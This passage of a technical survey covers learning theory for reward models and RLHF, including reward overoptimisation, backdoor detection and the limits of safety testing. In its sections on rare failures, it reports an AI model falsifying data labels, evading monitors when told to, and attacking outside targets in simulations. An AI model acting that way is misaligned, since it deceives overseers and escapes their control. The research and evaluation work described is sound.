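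true loss ≤ sample loss + ηΩ + 4 Rad + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2M )

Here η is the share of machine-made labels that are wrong, Ω is the largest possible loss, Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses, and M is the total number of pairs. The last term assumes losses between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, that term is 0.41 for 100 pairs and 0.04 for 10,000. For comparison, a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

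Machine-made labels reduce the last term of the bound by increasing M, but they add a penalty for wrong labels, which is why Liu and colleagues filter the machine-made labels. The theorem assumes the generated clips come from the same source as the others, but in the algorithm they depend on the current policy. In their experiments, training with 100 labelled comparisons plus generated ones worked about as well as a baseline with 2,000 labelled comparisons. People provided the labels for the locomotion tasks, and the labels for the robot-hand tasks came from the true reward.

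Useful values of Rad are hard to get for networks. The reward models in these experiments have over 65,000 weights and can almost certainly fit any answers to 100 comparisons, so Rad is too large to give a useful guarantee. The random-label experiments on image networks led to the same conclusion.

The guarantee is much better for linear rewards with limited weights, because the bound on their Rademacher complexity doesn't depend on the number of features. A developer can use this by freezing a pre-trained language model and training only a linear layer on top of it. The frozen network supplies the features, and its size doesn't affect the guarantee as long as it wasn't trained on the comparisons in the sample. With 4,096 features, for example, the VC dimension is at most 4,096, so about 410,000 noiseless comparisons would give the same expected error of 1% as 10,000 comparisons did with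 100 features. But if the frozen network lacks the features that matter to people, even the best linear reward will have a high error.

### Verifiers of long answers

For problems that require many steps, developers sometimes train a verifier, a reward model that judges whether an answer is right. In best-of-N selection, a base model writes N answers to each problem and the verifier picks one. This can fail if none of the N answers is right, or if the verifier misjudges at least one of them. If the base model answers correctly with probability α and the verifier errs on a share e of the model's answers, the chance of failure is therefore at most

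(1 − α)^N + Ne

When α is 10% and e is 0.1%, this limit is 36% for 10 answers, 5% for 44 and 10% for 100. After a point, more answers mainly give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. The calculation is valid because each answer comes from the same base model that generated the verifier's training data.

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) studies how e depends on the length of the answers. It represents an answer as a string of T bits and assumes that a correct answer is one that an unknown next-bit predictor would generate. The predictor belongs to a class of VC dimension D, and each predictor in the class defines a possible verifier.

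If an answer counts as correct only when every bit matches, the VC dimension of the class of verifiers grows at most like D log T. To check an answer, we compare each bit with what the predictor would output after the preceding bits. Checking m answers takes mT yes/no decisions at known points, so by the Sauer-Shelah lemma, the logarithm of the number of possible labellings grows at most like D log(mT).

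If only the last bit counts, the dimension can grow in proportion to DT. The predictor might have reached its last bit by a different route from the answer being graded, so we have to consider every sequence of bits it could have written on the way. There are about 2^T of these for each problem, and the logarithm of 2^T is proportional to T. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. For every D and T, there is a case in which, if the verifier is trained on fewer than DT/2 graded answers, best-of-N selection has at least a 1-in-16 chance of an error rate of 1/256 (about 0.4%) or more. For answers of 1,000 bits, T is 1,000, while log₂T is about 10. A grade for the final result alone may therefore require far more data than a grade that depends on every step.

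The table compares best-of-N selection with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the predictor directly on examples of good answers. It shows how answer length affects each method when only the last bit of the answer counts.

| Situation | Supervised fine-tuning | Best-of-N with a learned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The class contains the correct predictor, and the examples follow it exactly | data needed grow at most like log T | data needed can grow like T |
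| The class doesn't contain the correct predictor | can fail on every problem, even with unlimited data | does well if some verifier in the class is nearly perfect |
| The class is finite and contains the correct predictor, but the examples vary | data needed can grow like T | data needed don't depend on T |

Fine-tuning fails completely in the middle row because the model predicts each bit from the correct earlier bits during training, but from its own earlier bits in use. Suppose the correct answer is 0 and then 1, and the class contains only two predictors. One always writes 0, so it gets one of the two training bits wrong. The other starts with 1 and then repeats the previous bit. It gets both training bits wrong, because after the correct first bit, 0, it predicts another 0. Fine-tuning therefore selects the predictor that always writes 0, and its final bit is always wrong. In use, the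 other predictor would write 1 and then 1, so its final bit would always be correct.

These results compare worst-case growth rates and don't provide practical sample sizes. The VC dimension of a large transformer is in the trillions, even before it is multiplied by the other factors in the bounds. Somerstep and colleagues use the results to interpret a 2021 experiment by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI. In that experiment, selection by a verifier overtook fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems as the number of training problems grew. This may be because even the larger model, with 175 billion weights, couldn't fit the example solutions perfectly, which would put it outside the conditions that favour fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning should catch up as models fit their examples better, especially on tasks with long answers.

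## What happens when a learned reward function is optimised

In best-of-N selection, each extra answer adds another chance that the verifier picks a wrong one. A similar problem arises whenever developers train a policy to score well on a reward model. Training moves the policy towards replies with high scores, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. A generalisation bound on the reward model's error doesn't cover the new policy's replies, because they come from a different distribution than the reward model's training data.

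### How much the error can grow

For a given prompt, let μ(y) be the probability that the original policy gives reply y, and π(y) the probability that the new policy does. Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on y. The average error under the new policy is

Σ π(y)e(y) = Σ (π(y)/μ(y)) × μ(y)e(y) ≤ W × Σ μ(y)e(y)

where W is the largest value of the density ratio π(y)/μ(y). The error after the shift is therefore at most W times the old error. We can't improve this factor in general, because all the errors might be on the replies for which the ratio is largest. If the new policy gives a reply that the original policy never gives, W is infinite and there is no guarantee.

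The ratio can be very large for text because the ratios for each token multiply. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token reply 10% more likely, the ratio for the whole reply is 1.1^200, or about 190 million.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is a mild form of optimisation for which W is easy to bound. It can return a reply y only if y is among the n draws from the original policy μ. This happens with probability at most nμ(y), so W is at most n.

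Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of the original policy's replies so much that they outscore all the others. The highest-scoring of n draws is then an overrated reply whenever at least one of the draws is overrated, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n.

| Draws (n) | Chance of selecting an overrated reply | Limit from the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 16% |
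| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100% |

The reward model is the same in every row, and a test on ordinary replies would show an error rate of 1%. The test would also show 1% if the model underrated the replies it misjudged so much that they lost to all others, but with four draws the model would then select a misjudged reply only once in 100 million times. The average error doesn't distinguish between these cases, but developers can do so by asking people to judge the winning replies. They have to repeat this when n changes.

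### Low error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when low error in a reward model guarantees low regret for a policy optimised against it. They measure the model's error as its average distance from the true reward on a data distribution D, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies, so it lies between 0 and 1. For an error level ε and a regret level L, they call D safe if every policy that is optimal for some reward model with error at most ε has regret below L.

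Their positive result is that D is safe for a small enough ε if it gives some probability to every possible action in every situation. We can prove this for single replies with true rewards from 0 to 1. Suppose D gives every reply a probability of at least q. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward can choose a worse reply over the best one only if the errors on these two replies add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. These errors contribute at least q times that difference to the average error, so the regret is at most ε/q.

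This requires an extremely small error when there are many possible replies. For the 10⁵⁰ ten-token replies in the earlier example, q is at most 10⁻⁵⁰. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 in this way would require an average error below 10⁻⁵¹, which no sample of comparisons could establish.

The negative results apply to larger errors. If some policy has a regret of at least L, and the replies it gives have a total probability below ε under D, then D is unsafe. For example, suppose a chatbot insults users in 0.01% of its replies. A reward model that gives insults the highest possible reward but is exactly right about all other replies has an average error of at most 0.01%, yet a policy that always insults users is optimal for it.

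Collecting different data doesn't always help. Suppose there are 1,000 styles of insult, and a policy that used only one of them, whichever it was, would have high regret. Whatever the data distribution, at least one style has a probability of 0.1% or less, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If the reward model's error can be larger than 0.1%, no distribution is safe.

These results show that a reward model with low error can lead to high regret, but not that training would produce such a model. A network trained on many examples of rudeness may well give low scores to a style of insult that was not in its training data.

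### What a penalty for change can do

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy, equal to λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original. The policy that maximises the average learned reward minus this penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

μ(y) × e^(r(y)/λ)

where r is the learned reward. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, the density ratio W is at most e^(1/λ). The penalty then does turn a bound on the old error into a bound on the new one. With λ = 1 the error grows by a factor of at most 2.7, but the policy can't change much. With λ = 0.1 the factor can be as large as 22,000.

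Many reward models have no upper or lower limit on their scores, and for these the penalty puts no fixed limit on W. Suppose ordinary replies have a true reward of 1 and the reward model scores them correctly. Once in a million replies, the original policy gives a harmful reply with a true reward of 0, which the reward model scores 2.4. The reward model's average error under the original policy is then 0.0000024. With λ = 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the harmful reply by e^14, from one in a million to about 1.2 to 1, so the new policy gives it 55% of the time.

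The problem is worse for rarer replies. If the harmful reply were a thousand times rarer, raising its score by another 0.7 would keep its odds the same, while its contribution to the average error would fall almost a thousandfold. Fluri and colleagues prove that low error and high regret can coexist under KL penalties and other common forms of regularisation. The penalty gives better protection if the original policy is already good, because a large λ keeps the new policy close to it. But developers train on a reward model to improve on the original policy.

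A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that the new policy's replies are reliable. Best-of-100 selection has a divergence of at most ln 100 − 0.99, or about 3.6, yet the reward model in the earlier example selected an overrated reply 63% of the time.

### Rewards that no amount of data can distinguish

So far the learned reward has been wrong about replies that are rare in the data. It can also be wrong because some reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well, so more data can't tell us which is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes this ambiguity for tasks with several steps, where the reward for a step can depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ.

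One transformation, potential shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot starts in a hall, where Φ is 0, next to a kitchen, where Φ is 10. Entering the kitchen adds 9 to the reward, and each further step there adds −1. If the robot stays forever, the discounted total of these −1s is −9, which cancels the 9. If it returns to the hall on the next step, that step adds −10, which is worth −9 after discounting. The shaping adds nothing to the total whatever the robot does, so we can't detect it by comparing complete courses of action from the hall. It doesn't affect which policy is best.

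Other ambiguities become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a gamble wins or loses with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 for a win and 0 for a loss, and another gives 4 for a win and 6 for a loss. Both give the gamble an average reward of 5, so a robot that can choose a certain reward of 7 instead will do so under either function, and we can't infer from its choices which one it follows. If the probability of winning rises to 90%, the averages become 9 and 4.2, so the robot would gamble under the first function but still take the certain reward under the second. Asking people whether they would rather see a win or a loss would distinguish the functions, so the remaining ambiguity depends on the kind of data.

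In the usual model of human preferences, people compare short stretches of behaviour by the sum of their rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives three cases in which these comparisons don't determine the best policy. In some environments, even noise-free comparisons never give enough information. In another case, reward functions differ by a constant in a task that can end early. For example, a robot in a maze should leave as soon as possible if the reward is −1 per step, but stay for ever if it is +1. The two reward functions differ by 2 at every step, so they give identical preferences between stretches of equal length. In the third case, people compare only single steps, and their answers contain no information about the discount factor.

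Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same policy in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so removing a harmful ambiguity requires new kinds of data or further assumptions.

### Measuring differences that affect behaviour

To say that a learned reward function is nearly right, we need a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on decisions. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers doesn't do this, because multiplying all rewards by a million creates a huge distance but changes no decision. It can also be tiny when the difference matters. If all the rewards are very small, negating them barely changes the numbers but reverses every preference between policies.

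Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances between reward functions called standardised reward comparison (STARC) metrics. They use an earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when we can turn one into the other by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that preserve the average reward of every action, like those in the gamble. A STARC metric first replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions related by shaping and average-preserving changes. It then scales both standard versions to a fixed size and measures the distance between them.

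For single replies to one prompt, we can get the standard version by subtracting the average reward. In the earlier example, the true rewards of a bad, a fair and an excellent reply were 0, 1 and 1.5, and the learned rewards were 0, 1 and 10. After subtracting the averages and scaling to length 1, the true rewards become −0.77, 0.15 and 0.62, and the learned ones become −0.47, −0.34 and 0.81. Half the ordinary distance between these lists is 0.31, where 0 means identical preferences and 1 means opposite preferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts almost all pairs of reward functions near 0.5 on this scale. But the formula gives about 0.71 for two unrelated functions with many outcomes, because their scaled lists are nearly at right angles.

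The distance limits how much true reward we can lose by optimising the wrong function. Suppose a policy changes from always giving fair replies to giving bad ones 90% of the time and excellent ones 10% of the time. The learned reward stays at 1, but the true reward falls from 1 to 0.15, a loss of 57% of its range. In this example, that is the worst loss from any change that doesn't lower the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on this worst loss in any finite environment. Multiplied by another constant, it is a lower limit, so a large distance means that some change of policy would be harmful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that any two distances that give both limits agree up to constant factors.

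An earlier distance, EPIC, has a regret guarantee only for optimal policies, while the STARC guarantee covers any change from one policy to another. In experiments by Skalse and colleagues, STARC distances could also track the worst loss much more closely than EPIC did. Unlike EPIC, however, the STARC distance between two reward functions can depend on how the environment behaves. Computing either distance requires the true reward function, so developers can use them in simulated tasks but not to check a reward model against what people want.

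### Two generalisation bounds for RLHF

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between the objective developers measure during training and the one they would like to measure. The measured objective uses the learned reward on n prompts, with K replies each, and an estimate of the KL penalty. The ideal objective uses the true reward on all prompts and the exact KL penalty.

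Part of the gap is sampling error. To stabilise training, developers often clip the quantity ln(π(y)/μ(y)), which they use to estimate the penalty, so that it stays between −τ and τ. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sampling error is then at most

(1 + 2λτ) × ( √(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2nK) )

With 10,000 prompts, four replies to each, λ = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 0.044. It holds only if the policy doesn't depend on these prompts and replies. If developers use them to choose among M saved versions of the policy, they can use a PAC-Bayes version of the bound, which adds a ln M term under each square root.

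Another part, the reward shift error, comes from using the reward model on the new policy's replies. Tang and colleagues bound it by C × √S, where S is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution and C is the root mean square of the density ratio on that distribution. C is often much smaller than the largest ratio, W. For best-of-100 selection, C is 7.1. If the reward model is off by 1 on the overrated 1% of replies and exactly right on the rest, √S is 0.1 and the bound is 0.71, compared with an actual average error after selection of 0.63 and a bound from W of 1. For best-of-16 selection, W gives the tighter bound, 0.16 compared with 0.29.

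The last part comes from the clipping, which makes the measured penalty differ from the exact one by an amount that more prompts don't reduce. Tang and colleagues calculate which τ gives the lowest total bound. With the numbers above, that τ clips about 4.4% of the replies. If developers set τ using the same replies, the theorem no longer strictly applies.

Developers can easily meet the sampling assumptions by drawing fresh prompts from the source they care about. The theorem also requires C to be finite. It is for most language models, because they give every reply some probability, but it may be enormous. If the original policy gave a reply with probability 10⁻²⁰ and the new policy gives it half the time, C is at least 5 billion. The bound also depends on the reward model's squared error relative to the true reward. Tang and colleagues say comparisons usually don't reveal this error. Even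 when the gap between the two objectives is small, a policy can do badly on both.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far a policy falls short of the best one when the objective includes the KL penalty. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training prompts. This rate doesn't depend on the number of features. The main condition, feature coverage, roughly requires the features of every possible reply to every prompt to be close to combinations of features that the policy met in training. The remaining difference must shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

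Feature coverage is plausible for common patterns but not for rare ones. If a feature appears in one prompt in a million and isn't a combination of others, a sample of 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. The condition must hold for every prompt, however rare, so one missing feature breaks it. The bound also contains a constant that becomes very large if the training prompts barely cover some direction in the space of features.

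Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that training uses the true reward itself. Their setting is closer to training with a program that checks answers than to training with a learned reward, and the theorem doesn't cover mistakes in a reward model. They warn that ignoring this kind of misspecification could lead people to underestimate alignment errors. Their analysis uses n² steps of ordinary gradient ascent to reach the 1/√n rate, or 100 million steps for 10,000 prompts. The version that uses one prompt per step needs n⁴ steps. They checked the rates in small simulations with 24 and 32 features.

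### Correcting the reward model for the shift

If the reward model is inaccurate on the new policy's replies, developers can retrain it with more weight on comparisons between replies that the new policy is likely to give. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a way to do this without collecting new labels. The method weights each comparison by the product of the density ratios of its two replies. On average, the weighted loss on the old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on comparisons of the new policy's replies.

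More data from the original policy may not solve the problem by itself. If no function in the class equals the true reward, the function that best fits the old replies may differ from the one that best fits the new replies. The learner needs the second, but even unlimited data from the original policy would lead it to the first. This particular problem disappears if the class contains the true reward.

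Large weights loosen the paper's error bound, because the largest weight multiplies every term. With 100,000 comparisons, losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, one of these terms is 0.009 if all the weights are 1. If each reply's density ratio can be as high as 10, a pair can have a weight of 100 and the term grows to 0.86, which is too large to be useful.

In their language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used a large reward model instead of humans to label the comparisons and then to judge how often each trained policy's reply was better than a reference reply. The table compares standard reinforcement learning with their method after three rounds of training.

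| Task and model | Standard method | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and about three points for chatbots. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Only the first row averages several training runs.

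Reweighting explains only part of this improvement. After each round, the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a separate test on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also much closer to 1 than in the theory, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying too much. This would turn a weight of a million into 1.014. The experiments therefore show that the full method helps in these tasks, but they are weak evidence for the theorem's explanation.

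### When the learner chooses its own queries

Developers can also collect new labels on the current policy's replies. The learner's earlier results then determine which replies people judge next, so the examples are no longer independent draws from one source. We can't work out from the VC dimension how many labels this takes.

Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced the eluder dimension for this setting in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. Suppose for simplicity that the answers have no noise. A new query is independent of the earlier ones if two functions in the class agree on all the earlier queries but disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every query is independent of those before it. It is therefore the largest number of times the learner can be uncertain about the next answer after seeing all the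 previous ones.

Exact agreement is too strict when the answers are noisy numbers, so we choose a scale ε. A new query is independent of the earlier ones if two functions can differ by more than ε on it even though the square root of the sum of their squared differences on the earlier queries is at most ε. The dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed scale of at least ε, each query is independent of those before it.

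Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible replies is excellent and the rest are worthless, and the class has one function for each reply that could be the excellent one. The VC dimension is 1, because no function labels two replies excellent. Typical cases are easy to predict, since a function that labels every reply worthless is wrong on only 0.1% of replies drawn at random. But a policy needs to find the excellent reply. A learner might try 999 replies before it knows which one is excellent, and the eluder dimension of this class is 999.

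Filters that compare a score with a threshold have VC dimension 1 but infinite eluder dimension, because a learner can keep querying scores closer and closer to the threshold from one side. Binary search would avoid most of those queries, so the eluder dimension can overstate how many queries a learner needs when it chooses them well.

Rewards that are linear in k features are much easier. Without noise, their eluder dimension is k, because the answers to k queries with linearly independent features determine the reward of every other reply. With noise, it grows like k ln(1/ε). Russo and Van Roy prove that a learner can keep its total regret over T queries to order √(DT ln N), where D is the eluder dimension at a small scale and N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class. The learner does this by always trying the reply with the highest reward under any function consistent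 with the data. For linear rewards, the total regret is of order k√T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per query tends to zero as T grows.

This doesn't extend easily to neural networks. In 100 dimensions, we can choose more than a million directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. For each one, there is a ReLU unit that outputs 0.5 in that direction and 0 in all the others. Finding the right direction is then the same search problem as finding the single excellent reply. A single ReLU unit with 100 inputs therefore has an eluder dimension above a million at fine scales, although its pseudo-dimension is at most 101. As with the VC dimension, this is a worst case, and real reward functions may be much easier to search.

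### A research programme on learned goals

Joar Skalse, a co-author of several of these papers, sets out a wider plan in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* to study how best to express goals, how close a learned goal must be to the intended one, which learning methods get that close, and how to optimise a goal that is slightly wrong. One aim is to obtain guarantees like those of PAC learning, such as a 95% probability that a given number of comparisons produces a reward function within a stated STARC distance of the true one.

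Some parts of such a guarantee exist. Skalse and co-authors have worked out how far a policy can optimise a learned reward without lowering the true one, given a limit on the STARC distance between the two rewards. There is still no proof that practical training data achieve such a limit. The negative results of Fluri and colleagues show that a low average error isn't enough, so the proof would need stronger data or stronger assumptions about the reward. Most of Skalse's results on what data can reveal also concern unlimited data and don't establish how many examples are enough.

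Skalse argues that safety assurances for very powerful systems should be quantitative and rest on assumptions that others can inspect. He doesn't think purely empirical tests can provide such assurances. He concentrates on reward functions because methods that imitate people are limited by what people already know how to do. He thought a mathematical theory of how to specify goals might be possible within one to three years if the subject got more attention.

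In the comments, one reader doubted that the programme tackles this problem and thought it might instead help identify which reward functions people can realistically specify. Skalse replied that the programme could come close to solving the problem if reward learning can solve it at all, and could otherwise show why reward learning can't. Another commenter agreed with Skalse that testing behaviour in one environment gives no assurance about behaviour in others.

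The programme also depends on assumptions about people that are certain to be somewhat wrong. For example, a method that infers preferences from behaviour needs a model of how people discount the future, and Skalse has found that even a very small error in that model can produce a badly wrong reward function. Most of the theory assumes a single agent that can observe its whole environment. Skalse has also proved that ordinary reward functions can't express some reasonable goals, such as certain ways of balancing several objectives or avoiding risk.

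Even a perfect reward function wouldn't guarantee that the trained system pursues the goal it describes. Alignment researchers call this problem inner alignment. Skalse says that his programme doesn't address it and that it may be a bigger problem than getting the reward function right.

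## Rare failures and hidden behaviour

A true error of 0.01% limits how often a filter is wrong, but not which messages it gets wrong. If one message in 10,000 on the forum is a threat of violence, a filter that accepts every threat and handles everything else correctly has a true error of 0.01%. Generalisation bounds limit an average over a distribution, so they permit any behaviour on a set of inputs that is improbable enough. A worst-case guarantee would cover every input, however rare. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Hilton (2024) points out that methods such as RLHF are good at improving average performance on the training distribution but don't give good worst-case guarantees.

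The difference matters most when someone is looking for inputs that make a system fail. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the language model resisted 99.79% of test attacks that planted malicious instructions in material it was reading. If every new attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts.

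### What a clean test record supports

As with a filter that makes no mistakes on fresh messages, a system that fails on a share p of cases passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that we can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but n clean tests by themselves can't support any figure below about 3/n.

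| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

For a system that people use a billion times, we would need three billion tests without a failure to support the claim that the expected number of failures is at most one. Even then, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 63%. These figures assume the favourable case in which nobody used the test data to choose the system.

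Small tests easily miss behaviour that occurs in a fraction of a percent of cases. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra before its release, gave it a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would find no falsified labels 84% of the time.

In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained what harm inaccurate labels would do, and Apollo found no false labels. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the failure rate, or 150,000 failures in a billion runs. But all these runs used the same simulated task, so the limit doesn't cover the other things people ask the model to do. More runs of that task wouldn't change this, just as more replies per prompt don't make up for having few prompts.

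OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work, with Astra taking the final turn. An automated monitor flagged no case at its highest severity level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.0055% on the flag rate, or 55,000 flags in a billion such tasks. If the monitor catches half of the real cases, the limit on real cases is twice as high. The monitor may well miss some, since OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

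Fewer tests are enough if we know which circumstances to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises that appeared to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. A failure that is very rare in ordinary use can therefore be common in particular circumstances, and a few hundred tests in those circumstances will find it, provided someone thinks of them first.

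### A game about a hidden change

When testing can't rule out a rare failure in advance, we can check each input as it arrives and block the answer if something looks wrong. In a 2024 paper from ARC, Christiano and colleagues studied a precise version of this problem. They considered backdoors, changes to a model that alter its behaviour on a particular input (the trigger) and leave it almost the same elsewhere.

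Their game has an attacker and a defender, and a class of yes/no functions that both know.

1. The attacker, who also knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a changed function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but can disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
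4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees a full description of the function and can run it on more random inputs, then either accepts the input or raises an alarm.

The defender wins by accepting in the first case or raising an alarm in the second. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

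The trigger must be random because otherwise nothing distinguishes the original function from the changed one. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that disagree on one input and use either one as the original, so the defender could do no better than guess which function had been changed.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose there are a million equally likely messages and each filter in the class blocks exactly one of them, so the VC dimension is 1. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, f could block the trigger and f* could block some other random message. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a filter that blocks one random message, together with an unrelated message that it accepts, and so could hardly tell the two apart.

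In the actual game, the attacker chooses f first, and the message that f blocks is almost certainly not the trigger. In that case, only the filter in the class that blocks the trigger disagrees with f on it. The defender can raise an alarm whenever the filter blocks the message that has just arrived, and will almost always be right.

### The defendability theorem

Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best achievable confidence is

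max( 1/2, 1 − c × d × ε )

where c stays between two fixed positive numbers as d grows. The defender can therefore do much better than guessing if the share of changed inputs is small compared with 1/d. Their proof gives explicit limits. Some method achieves a confidence of at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that guessing always achieves 1/2.

The upper limit comes from a set of inputs that the class shatters, where the labels of the other inputs contain no information about the label of the suspicious one. A defender who sees the whole function still can't tell whether that label is the original, for the same reason that a learner can't predict a random label it hasn't seen.

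### Relearning from small samples

To reach the lower limit, the defender tries to predict how the original function would have labelled the suspicious message, and raises an alarm if the given function's label differs from the prediction.

The defender draws m − 1 random messages, labels them with the given function, and learns from these labels with the one-inclusion-graph method, whose error is at most d/m. Even if the given function is the changed one, a small sample will probably contain no message on which it differs from the original. The labels are then the same ones the original would have given, so the method usually predicts the original's label for the suspicious message too.

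A prediction can go wrong in two ways. The sample may include a changed message, with probability at most (m − 1)ε, or the method may err even with the original labels. A larger sample makes the method more accurate but is more likely to include a changed message. Christiano and colleagues choose m just above 1/(5ε), so the chance of including one is at most one in five.

That is still too high for a reliable alarm, so the defender repeats the procedure r times with new samples and takes a majority vote. The samples are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that changed messages affect a quarter or more of the votes is at most e^(−r/200). With 2,000 votes this is less than 0.005%.

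Voting doesn't remove the method's own errors in the same way, because every vote is about the same suspicious message, which the method may usually get wrong. Markov's inequality limits the resulting chance of a wrong decision to 2d/m for the original function and 4d/m for the changed one. These two bounds average 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

Suppose the class has VC dimension 1,000 and the change affects one input in a million. Each sample then has 200,000 messages, and if a sample contains no changed message, its prediction is wrong with probability at most 0.5%. The defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. With 2,000 votes, this takes 400 million messages, but the given function labels them all, so no human has to.

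If the change affects one input in a thousand, the same recipe allows only 200 messages per sample, which is too few to learn a class of dimension 1,000. A sample of 10,000 would be large enough to learn something, but would contain only about ten changed messages.

| Share of inputs changed | Confidence from relearning and voting, or guessing | Limit for any method |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
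| One in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| One in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| One in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

In the last row, little beyond guessing is possible. In the third row, the theorem leaves a wide gap between what the method guarantees and what might be achievable.

### Detection and learnability

The VC dimension therefore determines both how many examples a learner needs and how small a change a defender can detect. A learner can make up for a high dimension with more data, but a defender can't, because the defender's labels come from the suspect function and a larger sample includes more of the changed cases.

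The guarantee is very weak for neural networks. Some networks with ten billion weights have a VC dimension of at least 3.6 trillion, and for them the explicit guarantee is better than guessing only if the change affects fewer than about one input in 100 trillion. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a less technical account of the paper, points out that the defence uses learning, so it will do better than the theorem guarantees wherever learning does.

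Any fast PAC learning method can replace the slow one-inclusion-graph method, so every class that is learnable in practical time is also defendable in practical time, provided the change is small enough. Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no defender with realistic computing time can do noticeably better than guessing for rich classes such as logic circuits of moderate size.

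Detection is sometimes easier than learning, for example with decision trees. A decision tree asks yes/no questions about an input, with each answer determining the next question, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k different questions receives a share 2^(−k) of them. If a change affects very few inputs, the trigger must therefore go through a long series of questions in either the original tree or the changed one. A random input rarely goes through a long series in the original tree, because that tree has a limited number of leaves, so a randomly chosen trigger usually goes through one in the changed tree.

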